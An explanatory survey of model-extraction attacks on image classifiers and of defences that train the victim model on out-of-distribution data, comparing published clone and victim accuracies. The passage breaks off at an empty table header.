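# Defending models against extraction by training on synthetic out-of-distribution data

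## How can a model be copied by someone who can only query it?

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on its answers to chosen queries. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights and training data on their own servers and let customers only send inputs, such as photographs, and receive predictions. But each prediction is also a label for the input that produced it, and someone who collects enough labelled inputs can train a second model on them. The copyist pays mostly for queries, rather than for the data collection, expert annotation and tuning that the owner paid for. Research on the problem mostly uses image classifiers, though commercial language models are exposed in the same way.

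Some defences train the deployed model to answer normally on the kind of data it was built for and misleadingly on everything else, so that an attacker who queries it with other data collects bad labels. This training needs examples of other data, and a defender who has none can synthesise them using a model of the original data. Whether the defence works depends on which queries attackers send.

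### What the attacker has and wants

The deployed model is the *victim model* and the copy is the *clone*. *In-distribution* data come from the same distribution as the victim model's training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data come from a different one. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that sorts dogs by breed and an attacker who queries it with pictures of cats, which are OOD for that model. The classifier has no output for "not a dog", so it assigns every cat to a dog breed.

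The model can answer a query with a *soft label*, which gives a probability for every class (0.6 beagle, 0.3 basset hound, and so on), or a *hard label*, which gives only the top class.

Attackers in this literature do not know the victim model's architecture, weights or training data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that their queries are also limited, because providers charge for them or cap the rate. Defenders are not much better informed. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists the attack strategy, the clone's architecture and whether a given query is malicious among the things a defender typically does not know.

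Attackers also differ in their motives. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) distinguishes theft, where the clone must do the victim model's job well enough to compete with it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the clone to practice further attacks on the original.

Either way the procedure is ordinary supervised training with the victim model as the labeller. Write $V(x)$ for the victim model's answer to an input $x$, $C_\theta(x)$ for the clone's answer under parameters $\theta$, and $Q$ for the distribution from which the attacker draws queries. The attacker looks for

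$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[D\big(V(x),\,C_{\theta}(x)\big)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i V_i(x)\log\big(V_i(x)/C_{\theta,i}(x)\big)$ over the classes $i$, which is zero when the two lists of probabilities match exactly. With hard labels it reduces to the usual training loss for classifiers, a penalty that grows as the clone gives less probability to the victim model's top class.

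The expectation is over $Q$, but the clone is judged on the victim model's own domain. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) defines the attacker's goal as minimising the probability that the clone and the victim model pick different classes on that domain. Because the domain is private, the attack minimises a loss on synthetic queries instead. A clone could match the dog classifier perfectly on cats and still classify dogs poorly. The difference between the two distributions also means the defender can change the victim model's answers on $Q$ while leaving its answers on in-distribution data as they are.

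*Clone accuracy* is the share of the victim model's in-distribution test set that the clone labels correctly. Researchers often divide it by the victim model's accuracy, so 0.90× means the clone gets nine-tenths as many correct answers as the victim. *Utility* is how well a defended model still serves honest users, usually measured by its in-distribution accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi define the defender's problem as making clone accuracy as low as possible while keeping the victim model's accuracy above a fixed threshold. Without the threshold, the defender could solve the problem by returning nonsense to everybody.

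### From a hundred handwritten digits to a clone

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) ran a small, early extraction. The victim model was a digit classifier that MetaMind trained and hosted for them, with 94.97% accuracy on held-out digits. Its interface returned only the predicted digit, without probabilities. To start without data from the victim model's dataset, they wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and converted them to the standard 28-by-28 greyscale format.

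They sent the hundred images to MetaMind and trained a clone on the labels that came back. It got 18.70% of the standard test digits right, where guessing would get about 10%. The next step was *Jacobian-based augmentation*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how each of the clone's outputs changes as each pixel changes. For every image, the attackers took the row for the class that the victim model had assigned, kept only the signs, and moved each pixel a small step accordingly:

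$$x' = x+\lambda\cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_C(x)[\tilde V(x)]\big)$$

Here $\tilde V(x)$ is the victim model's hard label and $\lambda$ was 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The attackers added the new images to the old ones, had MetaMind label the new ones, and retrained the clone from scratch. They reasoned that queries are most useful in directions where the output varies, since tracing the boundaries between classes takes more labels there. Six doublings took the set from 100 images to 6,400. Clone accuracy was 29.79% after the second, 40.64% after the fourth and 67.00% after the sixth. A parallel run that began with 150 genuine test-set digits ended at 81.20%.

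The 67% figure is the clone's accuracy against the true labels. *Agreement* is the share of inputs on which the clone and the victim model give the same label, right or wrong. Suppose the victim model is right on 95 of every 100 test digits and the clone on 67. Both are right on at least 62, so agreement is at least 62%. The victim model is right and the clone wrong on at least 28, so agreement is at most 72%. The exact figure depends on how many of the victim model's mistakes the clone also makes.

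A thief wants an accurate clone and would welcome one that corrected the original's errors, whereas reconnaissance requires a clone that agrees with the original, errors included. The goal of Papernot and colleagues was closer to reconnaissance, since they used their clones to design slightly altered digits that would fool the original. MetaMind's model misclassified up to 84.24% of the digits designed on the clone with 81% accuracy, and 78.72% of those designed on the clone with 67% accuracy. In a second test, on road signs, a clone with 60.12% accuracy fooled the original at least as often as clones with 71.42% accuracy. A defence can therefore make a clone much less accurate while leaving it largely as useful for reconnaissance.

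### Photographs of something else

Growing a dataset from a few seed examples proved to be a weak way to steal a model's function. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says the method succeeded only on small datasets, and *D-ADD* (2025) attributes the clones' low accuracy to their being meant to approximate decision boundaries rather than do the task. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used a cruder method, querying the victim model with a large set of public photographs.

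Researchers trained four victim models to classify 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. For each model, the attacker drew 60,000 images at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million photographs, and trained a clone on the soft labels the victim gave them. ImageNet covers 42% of the object classes, 1% of the bird species and none of the disease grades. The clone's accuracy was 75.4% on objects, compared with the victim's 78.8%, 68.0% against 76.5% on birds, and 47.7% against 58.1% on eye disease.

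The labels used to train these clones look absurd to a person, since a bird classifier has to label even a sofa as some kind of bird. Yet the clone could classify real birds of species that were absent from its training images. This probably worked partly because Orekondy and colleagues started with a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, so the queries mainly had to teach it how the victim model maps such features to classes. They also tried choosing images based on the victim model's earlier answers. This cut the queries needed to reach 68.3% on birds from 60,000 to 10,000 when the attacker's pool included the victim model's own training images, but it helped only slightly when the pool contained only outside photographs. About $30 worth of queries to a commercial face-analysis service produced a clone with 0.76 to 0.82 times the service's accuracy.

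The accuracy of the clone depends on which images are used as queries. Truong and colleagues attacked a victim model with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Queries from CIFAR-100, a sister set drawn from the same parent collection, produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers produced at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. They were surprised to find that random noise was enough to clone a victim model trained on house numbers with over 84% accuracy. They concluded that similarity between the queries and the victim model's data matters for complex tasks and much less for simple ones. This is compatible with the bird result, because ImageNet is broad and digit collections are narrow, and Orekondy and colleagues credited the size and diversity of their image pool.

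*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two test attacks. The other also trains a clone on the probabilities the target model returns for an auxiliary dataset.

### What a single answer gives away

A provider can withhold soft labels by returning only the top class, which leaves every prediction unchanged. For a model with 256 classes, a hard label carries at most 8 bits, enough to pick one class out of 256, while a soft label carries 255 independent numbers. If an attacker sends a photo of a sofa to a bird classifier, the soft label shows both that the model chose sparrow and how close it came to choosing wren, so the clone can learn about many class boundaries from one query. If the attacker then alters the photo slightly, the probabilities shift a little and reveal the slope of the victim model's function at that point. The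 top class usually stays the same, which reveals nothing about the slope.

When Orekondy and colleagues cloned the 256-class object model using only hard labels, the clones reached 0.76 to 0.84 times the accuracy of clones trained on full probabilities. Returning the top two probabilities raised this ratio to 0.91, and returning the top five raised it to 0.96. Rounding every probability to two decimals reduced the clones' accuracy by about one per cent. Returning only hard labels therefore hinders the attacker, but the less accurate clone may still be useful.

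### Queries from a generator

Seeds and surrogate photographs are both real images. In *data-free extraction* the attacker has no real data and generates every query. Truong and colleagues did this with a second network, a generator $G$, which turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an image. The victim model and the clone both label the image. The attacker then adjusts the clone to shrink the difference between the two answers and the generator to enlarge it:

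$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)}\big[\mathcal L\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\big]$$

As the clone improves on one kind of image, the generator shifts to kinds that the clone still gets wrong. This objective does not reward images for looking real.

Improving the generator requires the derivative of the loss with respect to the image, which the attacker cannot compute directly because it passes through the victim model, whose weights are hidden. Truong and colleagues estimated it by shifting the image slightly in random directions, querying the shifted versions, and measuring how the soft labels changed. They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose gradients shrink towards zero as the clone approaches the victim model, with the sum of absolute differences between the two models' logits. Logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities, and an attacker can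 recover them approximately from a soft label. The clones reached 0.99 times the victim model's accuracy on house numbers with 2 million queries, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10 with 20 million.

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *MAZE*, developed a similar attack at about the same time and compared all three sources of queries on four image classifiers. The clone's accuracy, as a fraction of the victim model's, was 0.90 to 0.99 with their generator, 0.52 to 0.97 with surrogate images and 0.13 to 0.69 with Jacobian-based augmentation. But the generator needed millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023), in *DisGUIDE*, estimated that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, which they thought defeated the purpose of stealing a model.

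DisGUIDE trains two clones at once. Both learn from the same queries but start from different random weights, and the generator is trained to produce images on which they disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them must differ from the victim model, so the image is worth querying. The attacker owns both clones and can compute their derivatives exactly, so training the generator requires no queries and no longer depends on soft labels. With hard labels alone, DisGUIDE reached 87.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8 million queries. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 62.04% with 10 million, compared with 43.56% for the best earlier attack.

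### When to stop

Researchers compute the accuracies they publish by checking the clone on the victim model's test set. An attacker without real data has no such set and must decide when to stop without knowing how good the clone is at that moment. Nguyen and colleagues reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 and found that the clone would have been 51.43% accurate if the attacker had stopped at 7.4 million queries and 74.10% accurate at 8.8 million. They suspect the cause is that each update to the generator shifts the distribution of the images, so the clone keeps having to learn from a new distribution and can lose some of what it learned from earlier images.

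Their method, MetaDFME, tries to keep successive batches alike. The attacker maintains a base generator with parameters $\theta_G$. In each round the attacker makes a copy, adapts it to the current clones with two gradient steps, and uses the adapted copy, $\hat\theta_G$, to produce the queries. The base then moves part of the way towards the copy:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G+\epsilon\,(\hat\theta_G-\theta_G)$$

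This update rule comes from meta-learning, the study of starting points from which a model adapts quickly to new tasks. The base generator is meant to accumulate features that are useful in every round, while the short adaptation adds what the current clones need. As in DisGUIDE, there are two clones, which continue to train on stored past queries.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the final clone accuracy, in per cent, of three data-free attacks. DisGUIDE and MetaDFME used only hard labels and had the query budgets shown. The 2020 attack by Truong and colleagues, which needs soft labels, had a budget two to three times as large.

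| Victim model's task | Queries | Victim model | 2020 attack | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 million | 95.06 | 55.77 | 79.96 | 90.26 |
| House numbers | 2 million | 96.48 | 86.25 | 95.40 | 95.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 million | 95.55 | 59.09 | 81.82 | 85.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 million | 77.28 | 24.26 | 50.21 | 56.42 |

MetaDFME's lead over DisGUIDE depends on the set-up. Rosenthal and colleagues reported hard-label figures of 87.93% and 62.04% for DisGUIDE, higher than anything MetaDFME reached on the same two datasets. According to Nguyen and colleagues, those earlier experiments had rescaled the victim model's data to the range of values that the generator produces. Nguyen and colleagues left that step out for every attack, because an outsider would rarely know the range. That seems more realistic, but MetaDFME, though better under those conditions,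 is not necessarily better under others.

The evidence that MetaDFME is more stable is also weaker than it looks. Over the third quarter of the query budget on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME averaged 81.52% with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.25 points, and DisGUIDE averaged 73.40% with ±0.80. But DisGUIDE's 51.43% clone comes from the same period, and it is more than twenty points below that average. Such a narrow interval must describe the average over many stopping points, whereas an attacker stops at only one. Nguyen and colleagues also report smaller swings along the whole accuracy curve, which is more relevant evidence. They have not tested the method on datasets of larger images such as ImageNet.

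The falling number of queries an attack needs may matter more to a defender than the clone's final accuracy. MetaDFME produced a clone with about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million hard-label queries, a tenth as many as the soft-label queries Truong and colleagues used to reach 0.92 times the victim model's accuracy. Wang and Luan's E³ attack uses language guidance to select its samples and gets results comparable to those of conventional generator-based methods with about 0.5% of the queries. Some attackers now use pretrained image generators to produce their queries.

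## How does training on out-of-distribution data hinder copying?

When a dog classifier assigns a cat to some breed, it usually gives that breed a lower probability than it would give the breed of a real dog. Kariyappa and Qureshi based a defence, Adaptive Misinformation, on this difference. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and recorded the *maximum softmax probability* of each answer. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, so an answer of 0.6 beagle, 0.3 basset hound and 0.1 for the rest has a maximum of 0.6. Held-out test images, which stood in for honest queries, mostly got high values. The CIFAR-100 photographs used by a Knockoff Nets attacker and the synthetic images produced by Jacobian-based augmentation clustered at lower values.

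However, the two groups overlap in confidence. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) measured this overlap for ordinary classifiers. A confidence cut-off that catches 95% of OOD images also catches 34.9% of genuine CIFAR-10 test images and 62.7% of genuine CIFAR-100 test images. A defender who gave false answers below such a cut-off would therefore mislead honest users on at least a third of their queries. The confidence gap between the two groups has to widen before the defender can use it to decide which queries to answer falsely.

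### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues widened it with *outlier exposure*, which means training a classifier to be unconfident on a set of auxiliary data. Write $P$ for the in-distribution data, $A$ for the auxiliary data and $V_y(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[-\log V_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim A}\Big[-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log V_i(x')\Big]$$

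The left-hand term is the usual classification loss. The right-hand term is smallest when all $k$ classes get the same probability, so a ten-class model learns to give each class a probability of 0.1 when the input is an outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text so that classification accuracy hardly changed.

At the same 95% detection rate, outlier exposure cut the share of wrongly flagged CIFAR-10 images from 34.9% to 9.5%, and of CIFAR-100 images from 62.7% to 38.5%. The outliers in these tests came from different datasets than the outliers in training. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also flag emojis. This generalization matters for model extraction because the defender does not know which images the attacker will send. But 38.5% is still a high false-alarm rate, and a defender with a CIFAR-100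 model would have to let many more attack queries through to avoid flagging so many honest ones.

### From an unsure answer to a false one

Kariyappa and Qureshi trained their victim model with outlier exposure and added a second network, the misinformation model $M$. They trained $M$ on the same in-distribution data with the loss $-\log(1-M_y(x))$, which is small when $M$ gives the correct class a low probability. $M$ therefore learns to give wrong answers about dogs. It is not trained on OOD data, so its answers about cats extrapolate from its errors about dogs.

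For each query, the defender computes the victim model's maximum softmax probability $m(x)$ and returns a blend of the two answers:

$$V'(x)=(1-\alpha)\,V(x)+\alpha\,M(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu\,(m(x)-\tau)}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the cut-off and $\nu$ sets how sharply the blend changes around it. With $\nu=1000$, the value in all their experiments, the blend is practically a switch. If $\tau$ is 0.90, a query with a maximum of 0.91 gets 99.995% of its answer from the victim model, and a query with 0.89 gets 99.995% from the misinformation model. Raising $\tau$ sends more attack queries to the misinformation model and more honest ones as well. (Kariyappa and Qureshi write at one point that lowering it catches more attack queries, but their formula implies the opposite.)

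An answer that outlier exposure has made almost flat can still help a clone, because it has a top class, which may be the one an undefended model would have chosen. Kariyappa and Qureshi wanted answers with no correlation to the true ones because they had tested an earlier defence, Prediction Poisoning, and found that clones could still learn from its answers. Prediction Poisoning perturbs the answer to every query, whether it comes from an honest user or an attacker. Even when they made the perturbation so strong that the victim model's accuracy fell to zero, clones of the digit and flower classifiers still reached close to 50%, because the perturbed answers remained related to the originals.

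Adaptive Misinformation was tested on classifiers for digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and 17 kinds of flower, against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries and against Jacobian-based augmentation. The most striking result was on flowers, where the clone reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, with the victim model at 91.1% in both cases. The victim scored 98.2% without the defence, so accuracy for honest users fell by about seven points. When the victim loses less than half a point, the defence reportedly lowers clone accuracy by up to 40%.

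The defence also harms some honest users in a way that average accuracy does not show. A badly lit photograph of a real beagle may fall below the cut-off, and the user who sent it then gets a deliberately wrong breed with no sign that it is wrong. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that the defence does not suit customers who use the probabilities in later processing.

An attacker who knows about the defence can keep only the confident answers, assuming they came from the real model. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that few of the attacker's queries get such answers, so the attack would need many more queries, and that the defender can adjust the two networks until their confidence looks the same. They don't test this, and their argument depends on the attacker having no reliable source of in-distribution inputs.

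### The two-part objective

Outlier exposure is one case of a more general recipe. The defender trains the victim model's parameters $\theta$ by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(V_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\big[R(V_\theta,x)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $R$ is a penalty that is low when the answer to $x$ would be useless to a clone. The defences in this family differ mainly in $R$, and some add further terms.

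The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between utility and protection. At zero, the network is an ordinary classifier, and at a very high value it could perform poorly on its task. How much the defender has to give up depends on how far $P$ and $A$ overlap. If no image could plausibly belong to both, a large network can satisfy both terms, and the exact weight should matter little. If they overlap, the two terms push the network's outputs in opposite directions on similar images, and $\lambda$ determines which term has the greater effect.

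Experiments with clearly separate datasets are consistent with this. The 2021 paper on the Ensemble of Diverse Models, a defence, reports that even a large weight caused almost no loss of accuracy. For DNF, a 2025 defence, weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 gave clone accuracies of 58.2%, 53.9% and 56.3%, while the victim model's accuracy stayed between 94.3% and 94.8%, so there was no steady trade-off between protection and accuracy. The conflict is sharper in *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the assumption that attack queries are OOD as increasingly unreliable. It keeps a two-part objective but simulates the attacker's queries with cropped, flipped and recoloured training images. These images are close to what honest users send, so any protection is more likely to reduce the model's utility.

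### Five models that disagree

Adaptive Misinformation has to decide whether each query is suspicious. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, avoided that decision. They trained five networks together so that all of them classify in-distribution images correctly but disagree on everything else. Their penalty is

$$R=\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(V_a(x),V_b(x))\big)$$

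where the sum runs over pairs of networks. The cosine is 1 when two networks return the same probabilities and 0 when they put all their probability on different classes. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine, so training concentrates on the pair that agrees most.

A secret function of the image selects one network to answer each query. All five networks would label a beagle correctly, so an honest user does not notice which one answered. But one network might tend to label cats as beagles and another as pugs, so two cats that go to different networks get unrelated labels. The clone then has to fit a function with abrupt jumps, and what it learns from that transfers poorly to dogs.

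The selecting function must give the same result when someone shifts or recolours an image slightly. Otherwise an attacker could send several versions of one image, reach all five networks and average out their disagreement. Kariyappa and colleagues used a small network trained on an unrelated, secret classification task, because its output tends to stay the same under such changes.

They attacked the ensemble with Knockoff Nets, using soft labels and at most 50,000 queries, and compared it with Adaptive Misinformation tuned to give the same victim accuracy. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

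| Victim model's task | Clone, no defence | Clone, Adaptive Misinformation | Clone, diverse ensemble | Victim, no defence | Victim, diverse ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90.18 | 83.5 | 51.34 | 99.49 | 99.50 |
| Clothing | 34.76 | 27.5 | 15.28 | 91.02 | 91.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39 | 77.2 | 68.50 | 94.83 | 94.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04 | 51 | 41.16 | 74.87 | 74.83 |
| 17 kinds of flower | 69.85 | 27.2 | 30.15 | 95.15 | 95.22 |

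Adaptive Misinformation looks much weaker here than in its own paper. When limited to a very small loss of accuracy for honest users, it lowers the clone's accuracy by two to nine points on four of the five tasks. The ensemble lowers it further on those four with no visible loss of accuracy for the defender's model, though the defender has to train and store five networks. A CIFAR-10 clone with 68.5% accuracy is still a usable classifier.

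Kariyappa and colleagues also tried the averaging attack on their own defence. For each image, the attacker sent five heavily altered versions and trained the clone on the average of the model's answers. On CIFAR-100 the clone's accuracy recovered to 50.98%, close to the 53.04% reached by copying an undefended model, and on flowers it rose from 30.15% to 54.78%. On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly, to 63.89%. They point out that averaging requires five times as many queries. That was a serious obstacle when attacks used 50,000 queries, but 250,000 is far fewer than the millions that data-free attacks use.

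### Training against a simulated clone

Neither of these defences takes into account how the clone learns. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Isolation and Induction*, put a simulated clone $C$ into the victim model's training and used it to work out which answers would help a copyist least. Their penalty on OOD data, the induction loss, is

$$R=\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x),V(x)\big)+\beta\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_C}\mathrm{KL}\big(C(x),V(x)\big)\big\rVert$$

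where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of gap that an attacker tries to close. It seems odd for a defender to reduce it. The idea is to close the gap before the attack starts, so that the attacker's training has little left to do. The other part of the penalty shrinks the gradient, which is the update that the clone would make after receiving the answer.

In the main experiments, the simulated clone stays untrained, so the victim model learns to answer outliers much as a network with random weights, untrained on the task, would. A real attacker's clone has different random weights and often a different starting point, so the protection has to carry over to other clones. Guo and colleagues also tried alternately training the simulated clone and the victim model, but called this approach almost unusable. One setting barely protected the model, with the clone reaching 77.23%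 accuracy. Another reduced the clone's accuracy to 40.40% but also lowered the victim model's to 64.95%.

The method also applies an isolation loss to in-distribution data. For each training image, Guo and colleagues compute the updates the clone would make from the correct label and from the victim model's answer, and they train the victim model so that these updates point in different directions. This conflicts with accuracy, because a victim model that returned the correct label with full confidence would make the updates identical. When the gradients of two losses conflict, they remove the component of one that opposes the other.

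The comparison used ResNet-18 for all three defences, and the victim models had similar accuracy. The attack was again Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 victim | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels | CIFAR-100 victim | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.71 | 79.55 | 69.60 | 76.63 | 50.89 | 27.44 |
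| Adaptive Misinformation | 94.30 | 75.32 | 63.08 | 75.00 | 24.07 | 15.99 |
| Diverse ensemble | 94.35 | 72.30 | 62.31 | 75.38 | 43.78 | 20.52 |
| Isolation and Induction | 94.32 | 69.54 | 60.33 | 75.50 | 9.71 | 22.01 |

The 9.71% for CIFAR-100 overstates the protection. An attacker who receives soft labels can keep only the top class (a hard label), which raises the clone's accuracy against Isolation and Induction to 22.01%. Defences should be compared on the attacker's better option, and by that measure Isolation and Induction is only two points ahead of Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-100. The gap between soft and hard labels was larger when Guo and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with another network, VGG-16. The clone's accuracy was 15.17% with soft labels and 66.36% with hard ones, compared with 82.35% with soft labels and no defence. Isolation and Induction seems to distort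 the probabilities much more than it changes the top class.

Under Adaptive Misinformation, the CIFAR-100 clone reached 51% accuracy in the 2021 comparison but only 24% in this one, although both attackers sent CIFAR-10 images. Part of the reason may be that the victim model lost 1.6 points of accuracy in this comparison and almost none in the 2021 one. The networks and auxiliary data also differed, so a clone's accuracy is hard to interpret without the victim's accuracy and the set-up.

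The attacker's choice of images can matter even more. When Guo and colleagues attacked the digit classifier with handwritten letters, the clone's accuracy was 98.58% under Adaptive Misinformation, 98.90% under the diverse ensemble and 89.02% under Isolation and Induction, compared with 99.39% without a defence. Kariyappa and colleagues had attacked the same ensemble method with pictures of clothing, and their clone reached 51.34%. When Guo and colleagues attacked the clothing classifier with handwritten characters, all three defences reduced the clone's accuracy from 71.58% to between 20% and 22%. Zhao and colleagues warn that false answers to OOD queries may fail against attackers who mimic legitimate inputs, and letters are apparently similar enough to digits to cause this failure. On these two tasks, the defences lowered the victim's accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

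### Early exits

The results for Adaptive Misinformation, the diverse ensemble and Isolation and Induction date from 2019 to 2023 and come from tests against older attacks, published in 2016 and 2018, mostly with 50,000 queries or fewer. They are good evidence of how each mechanism works but little evidence of how well it resists data-free attacks, which use far more queries.

In *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*, Luan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence, DNF, against such attacks. DNF uses an *early-exit network*, which has small classifiers attached at several depths. An image passes through the layers until one of these exits gives some class a probability above that exit's threshold, and the network returns that exit's answer. The thresholds rise from 0.90 at the earliest exit to 0.96 at a later one. Luan and colleagues first trained an ordinary victim model, then froze it and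 trained only the exits, which added 0.47% to the parameters of their CIFAR-10 network.

The training aims are opposite for the two kinds of data. Let $X$ be the input, $Z_i$ the features at exit $i$ and $Y$ the label, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. On in-distribution data, training lowers

$$I(X;Z_i)-I(Z_i;Y)$$

so that the features keep what predicts the label and drop other details of the image. On OOD data the signs are reversed, so the features keep irrelevant detail and become poor predictors of the label. Since OOD images have no correct label, the network's first exit supplies one. A further term controls confidence. It makes early exits unsure and the last exit confident on in-distribution data, and does the reverse on OOD data. Attack queries should then leave early with confident but meaningless answers,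 whereas outlier exposure would have made those answers flat.

Mutual information is hard to compute, so Luan and colleagues use a computable lower bound on $I(Z_i;Y)-I(X;Z_i)$. For in-distribution data, training raises this bound, and the true quantity can never be below it. Training lowers the same bound for OOD data, but the true quantity can stay high even as the bound falls. The mathematics therefore leaves a gap in the case for the OOD half of the method, which rests on experiments.

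On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the soft-label attack was the 2020 generator attack by Truong and colleagues, and the hard-label attack was DFMS-HL, a data-free method from 2022. The attacks on the other two tasks used real photographs of everyday objects. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each pair of figures shows accuracy in per cent, first without DNF and then with it.

| Victim model's task | Queries | Clone, soft labels | Clone, hard labels | Victim model |
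|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 87.36 → 53.91 | 84.67 → 76.51 | 94.91 → 94.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 million | 58.72 → 18.03 | 72.57 → 52.98 | 76.71 → 78.73 |
| 200 bird species | 23,000 | 55.49 → 15.32 | 31.29 → 16.01 | 81.18 → 80.13 |
| ImageNet-200 | 10,000 | 73.35 → 56.03 | 63.57 → 48.95 | 91.55 → 91.50 |

Under the soft-label generator attack, the copy's accuracy also fell from 98.76% to 55.97% on digits, with 2 million queries, and from 35.89% to 10.21% on a hundred ImageNet classes, with 200 million queries.

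The attacker again does better by discarding the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, switching to the hard-label method produces a clone with 76.51% accuracy, so DNF lowers the clone accuracy of the best available attack by about 11 points rather than 33. On CIFAR-100 the equivalent loss is about 20 points. DNF does better on the bird dataset, where neither kind of label gets the clone much above 16%. With soft labels on CIFAR-10, DNF was less effective than MeCo, a 2023 defence that perturbs the inputs and held the same type of clone to 51.68%. None of these tests includes DisGUIDE, an attack that needs far fewer queries.

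When attackers knew about DNF and built its confidence term into the clone's training, the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy rose from 53.91% to 57.62%. Giving the clone its own early exits brought it to 59.07%. Both attacks used soft labels, so neither combined knowledge of the defence with the hard-label method, which had already done better.

The exits separate attack queries from honest ones less cleanly than intended. On CIFAR-10, 54.9% of attack queries left at the first of the five exits, but another 35% reached the last two, compared with 8% of honest queries. Most honest queries left at the third exit or earlier, which cut the running time on honest CIFAR-10 images from 10.1 to 6.4 seconds. Because most queries of both kinds leave early, exit depth cannot fully explain the defence.

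### How much the out-of-distribution term contributes

Each of the newer methods combines OOD training with another component, such as an ensemble or extra exits, so the protection might come from that component. Tests that remove one component at a time give different answers for different defences.

The ensemble needs the OOD term to hinder copying. When Kariyappa and colleagues trained five networks without it and queried them in the same way, a CIFAR-10 clone reached 84.25% accuracy, barely below the 85.39% for a single undefended model. With the term, the clone reached only 68.50%. The OOD loss had a similar effect in DNF, where it lowered the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy from 78.90% to 52.88% and the victim model's by less than half a point.

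Isolation and Induction gets less protection from its OOD term, induction, alone. Against soft-label Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10, induction alone lowered the clone's accuracy only from 79.55% to 78.35%. Isolation alone, which needs no OOD data, lowered it to 75.21%, and the two together lowered it to 69.54%. Guo and colleagues explain that induction makes the clone learn less but does not mislead it. The diverse ensemble and DNF, by contrast, supply wrong or inconsistent labels. The attacks and networks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that false information protects a model better than missing information does. A misinformation model was added to outlier exposure for the same reason.

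Training these defences can take much longer than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured 3.5 times the ordinary training time for Adaptive Misinformation, 8.7 times for the diverse ensemble and 12.2 times for their own method, Isolation and Induction. They accept the longer training because a provider trains a model once and then answers millions of queries. Their method adds no computation per query, whereas Adaptive Misinformation runs two networks each time. DNF trains only its exits, which took about a minute on CIFAR-10 and about seven hours for a large image model. According to *ADS-C* (2026), the need to retrain and to have the original training data often makes training-time defences undesirable or even infeasible for models already in service. DNF greatly reduces the retraining by freezing the main network, but the defender still needs both in-distribution and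 OOD data to train the exits.

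## Where can a defender get out-of-distribution training data?

The simplest source is a public dataset collected for another purpose. Kariyappa and Qureshi used such datasets to train Adaptive Misinformation, and Luan and colleagues used public photographs and generated images to train DNF. The table lists this auxiliary data beside the queries used in their test attacks.

| Defence | Victim model's task | Auxiliary data | Attack queries |
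|---|---|---|---|
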